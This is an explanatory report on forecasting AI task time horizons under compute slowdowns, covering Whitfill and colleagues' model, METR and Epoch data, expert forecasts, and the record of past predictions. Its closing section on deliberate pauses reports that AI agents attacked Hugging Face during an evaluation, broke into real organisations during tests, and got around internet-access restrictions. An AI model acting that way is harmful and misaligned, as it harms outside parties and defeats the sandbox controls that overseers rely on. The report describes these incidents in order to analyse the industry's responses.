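Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, developed the case in the last row of the table. In their model, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. Algorithms improve according to Jones's equation, with the compute used for experiments as the only research input. Once algorithmic progress has settled at its long-run rate,

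growth rate of horizon = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute, and λ and β have the same meaning as before. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs and λ/β is the effect of more experiments. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon.

The formula requires γ to stay constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family differ in compute but use nearly the same methods. The horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, with γ at about 0.45. However, they estimated most of these horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them, and the line flattened slightly at the top. They call the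 result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

For future compute, they used OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Their model gives a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon starts out shorter and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

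Whitfill and colleagues also tested two of their assumptions. When they added human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Allowing γ to fall as compute grows had a far larger effect, increasing the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

METR's later data count against the one-week delays, and partly against the model. The model is based on compute and the horizon both growing at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. But the horizon has doubled much faster since 2024, while Epoch AI's estimates show no matching increase in the growth of training compute. Something other than the total amount of compute must have contributed, most likely the shift to reinforcement learning. If that shift gives only a one-time gain, the model may still describe the years after it.

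The model also assumes that AI researchers could not speed up progress without more compute. In a version of its own paper titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expects limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, and companies to partly make up for this by investing more in algorithms. It also considers substantial automation of research likely once horizons reach tens of hours. By METR's measurements, horizons reached that length in 2026.

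### What forecasters expect

AI Futures, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, put the doubling time of the horizon at 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Lewis notes that the group extrapolates the 80% horizon as far as 3 to 125 years of work. Going from the bottom of that range to the top takes 5.4 doublings, which would last less than two years at four months each but more than eight years at the 19 months in the last row of the table. A slowdown in compute would therefore make the dates in such forecasts less certain as well as later.

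Epoch AI thinks the bottlenecks to scaling before 2030 can probably be overcome. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of scientists for governments, mainly covers what has already happened. Genewein and colleagues cite its finding that in recent years models have improved faster and reached the top of many benchmarks. They think progress could continue without major obstacles until 2030, but could equally reach the limits of current methods by then.

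The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is much more cautious. When the institute surveyed it in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, compared with 2047 for forecasters with excellent records in other fields. The survey's definition requires AI to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so a panel member can expect month-long time horizons on software tasks before 2030 and still answer 2050 for AGI.

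Others call an exponential takeoff a myth. They argue that every exponential becomes an S-curve, that a single limit is enough to end it, and that compute, data and algorithms are all approaching their limits. An AI might then learn everything people know, they say, but new knowledge would require experiments in the real world, which take time however clever the experimenter is. They are right that limits eventually end exponential growth, but this doesn't determine how high the curve goes. Their argument about experiments implies a ceiling close to existing human knowledge. That argument is strongest for fields such as medicine and weakest for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check new results within seconds.

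### How earlier forecasts fared

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra then wrote that her forecast felt much too conservative and guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours.

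If the reported time horizon of about a work week (40 hours) in November is right, Cotra's first forecast was too low and the second was probably too high. Forty hours is at the top of her original range, and at the current pace it would grow to only about 52 hours by the end of December. The first forecast was too low because it assumed too long a doubling time. She started from Opus 4.5's five hours and relied mostly on the trend since 2019, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours. A doubling time of four months would have given almost 50.

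METR made a similar calculation in 2025. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 218 days, it would reach one month 4.8 years after o1's release, in late 2029. The doubling time has since halved.

In a milder example, Ho and colleagues showed that a straight line fitted to the Capabilities Index in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models arrived that month. They also extended the trend to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their conversion formula gives about 1,900 hours for that date, close to a full working year, so these appear to be weeks of 168 hours.

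Forecasts of AGI have moved even more. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median forecast from its own experts substantially underestimates progress.

Nearly all these errors run in the same direction, but they come from a period when compute grew quickly throughout. They are good evidence that forecasters underestimated what the inputs could achieve, but weak evidence about what happens when growth in the inputs slows. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues more generally that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

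### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also slow down by choice. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. On 18 August it announced that it had paused one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models broke into real organisations during tests. In late September, after another agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI paused the remaining training and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

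None of this happened because a resource ran out, so the formulas for resource limits do not apply. A pause delays progress without changing the doubling time afterwards. At four months per doubling, two weeks without progress leave the horizon about 8% shorter than it would have been. If all leading developers paused for a quarter of the time, the average doubling time would rise from 4 months to 5.3. The real effect is probably smaller, because the company can still use some of its chips for other research and its competitors may carry on.

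A long pause by every leading developer could delay progress more than a shortage of chips would, but nobody can calculate its length from supply data. The length depends on how quickly companies find safeguards they trust, what governments require, and whether rivals follow. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

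Pauses also make the trend harder to interpret. METR and Epoch AI plot models by release date, so when a company withholds a model it already has, progress looks slower than it is. If later measurements show a plateau in late 2026, forecasters should first check which models developers held back.
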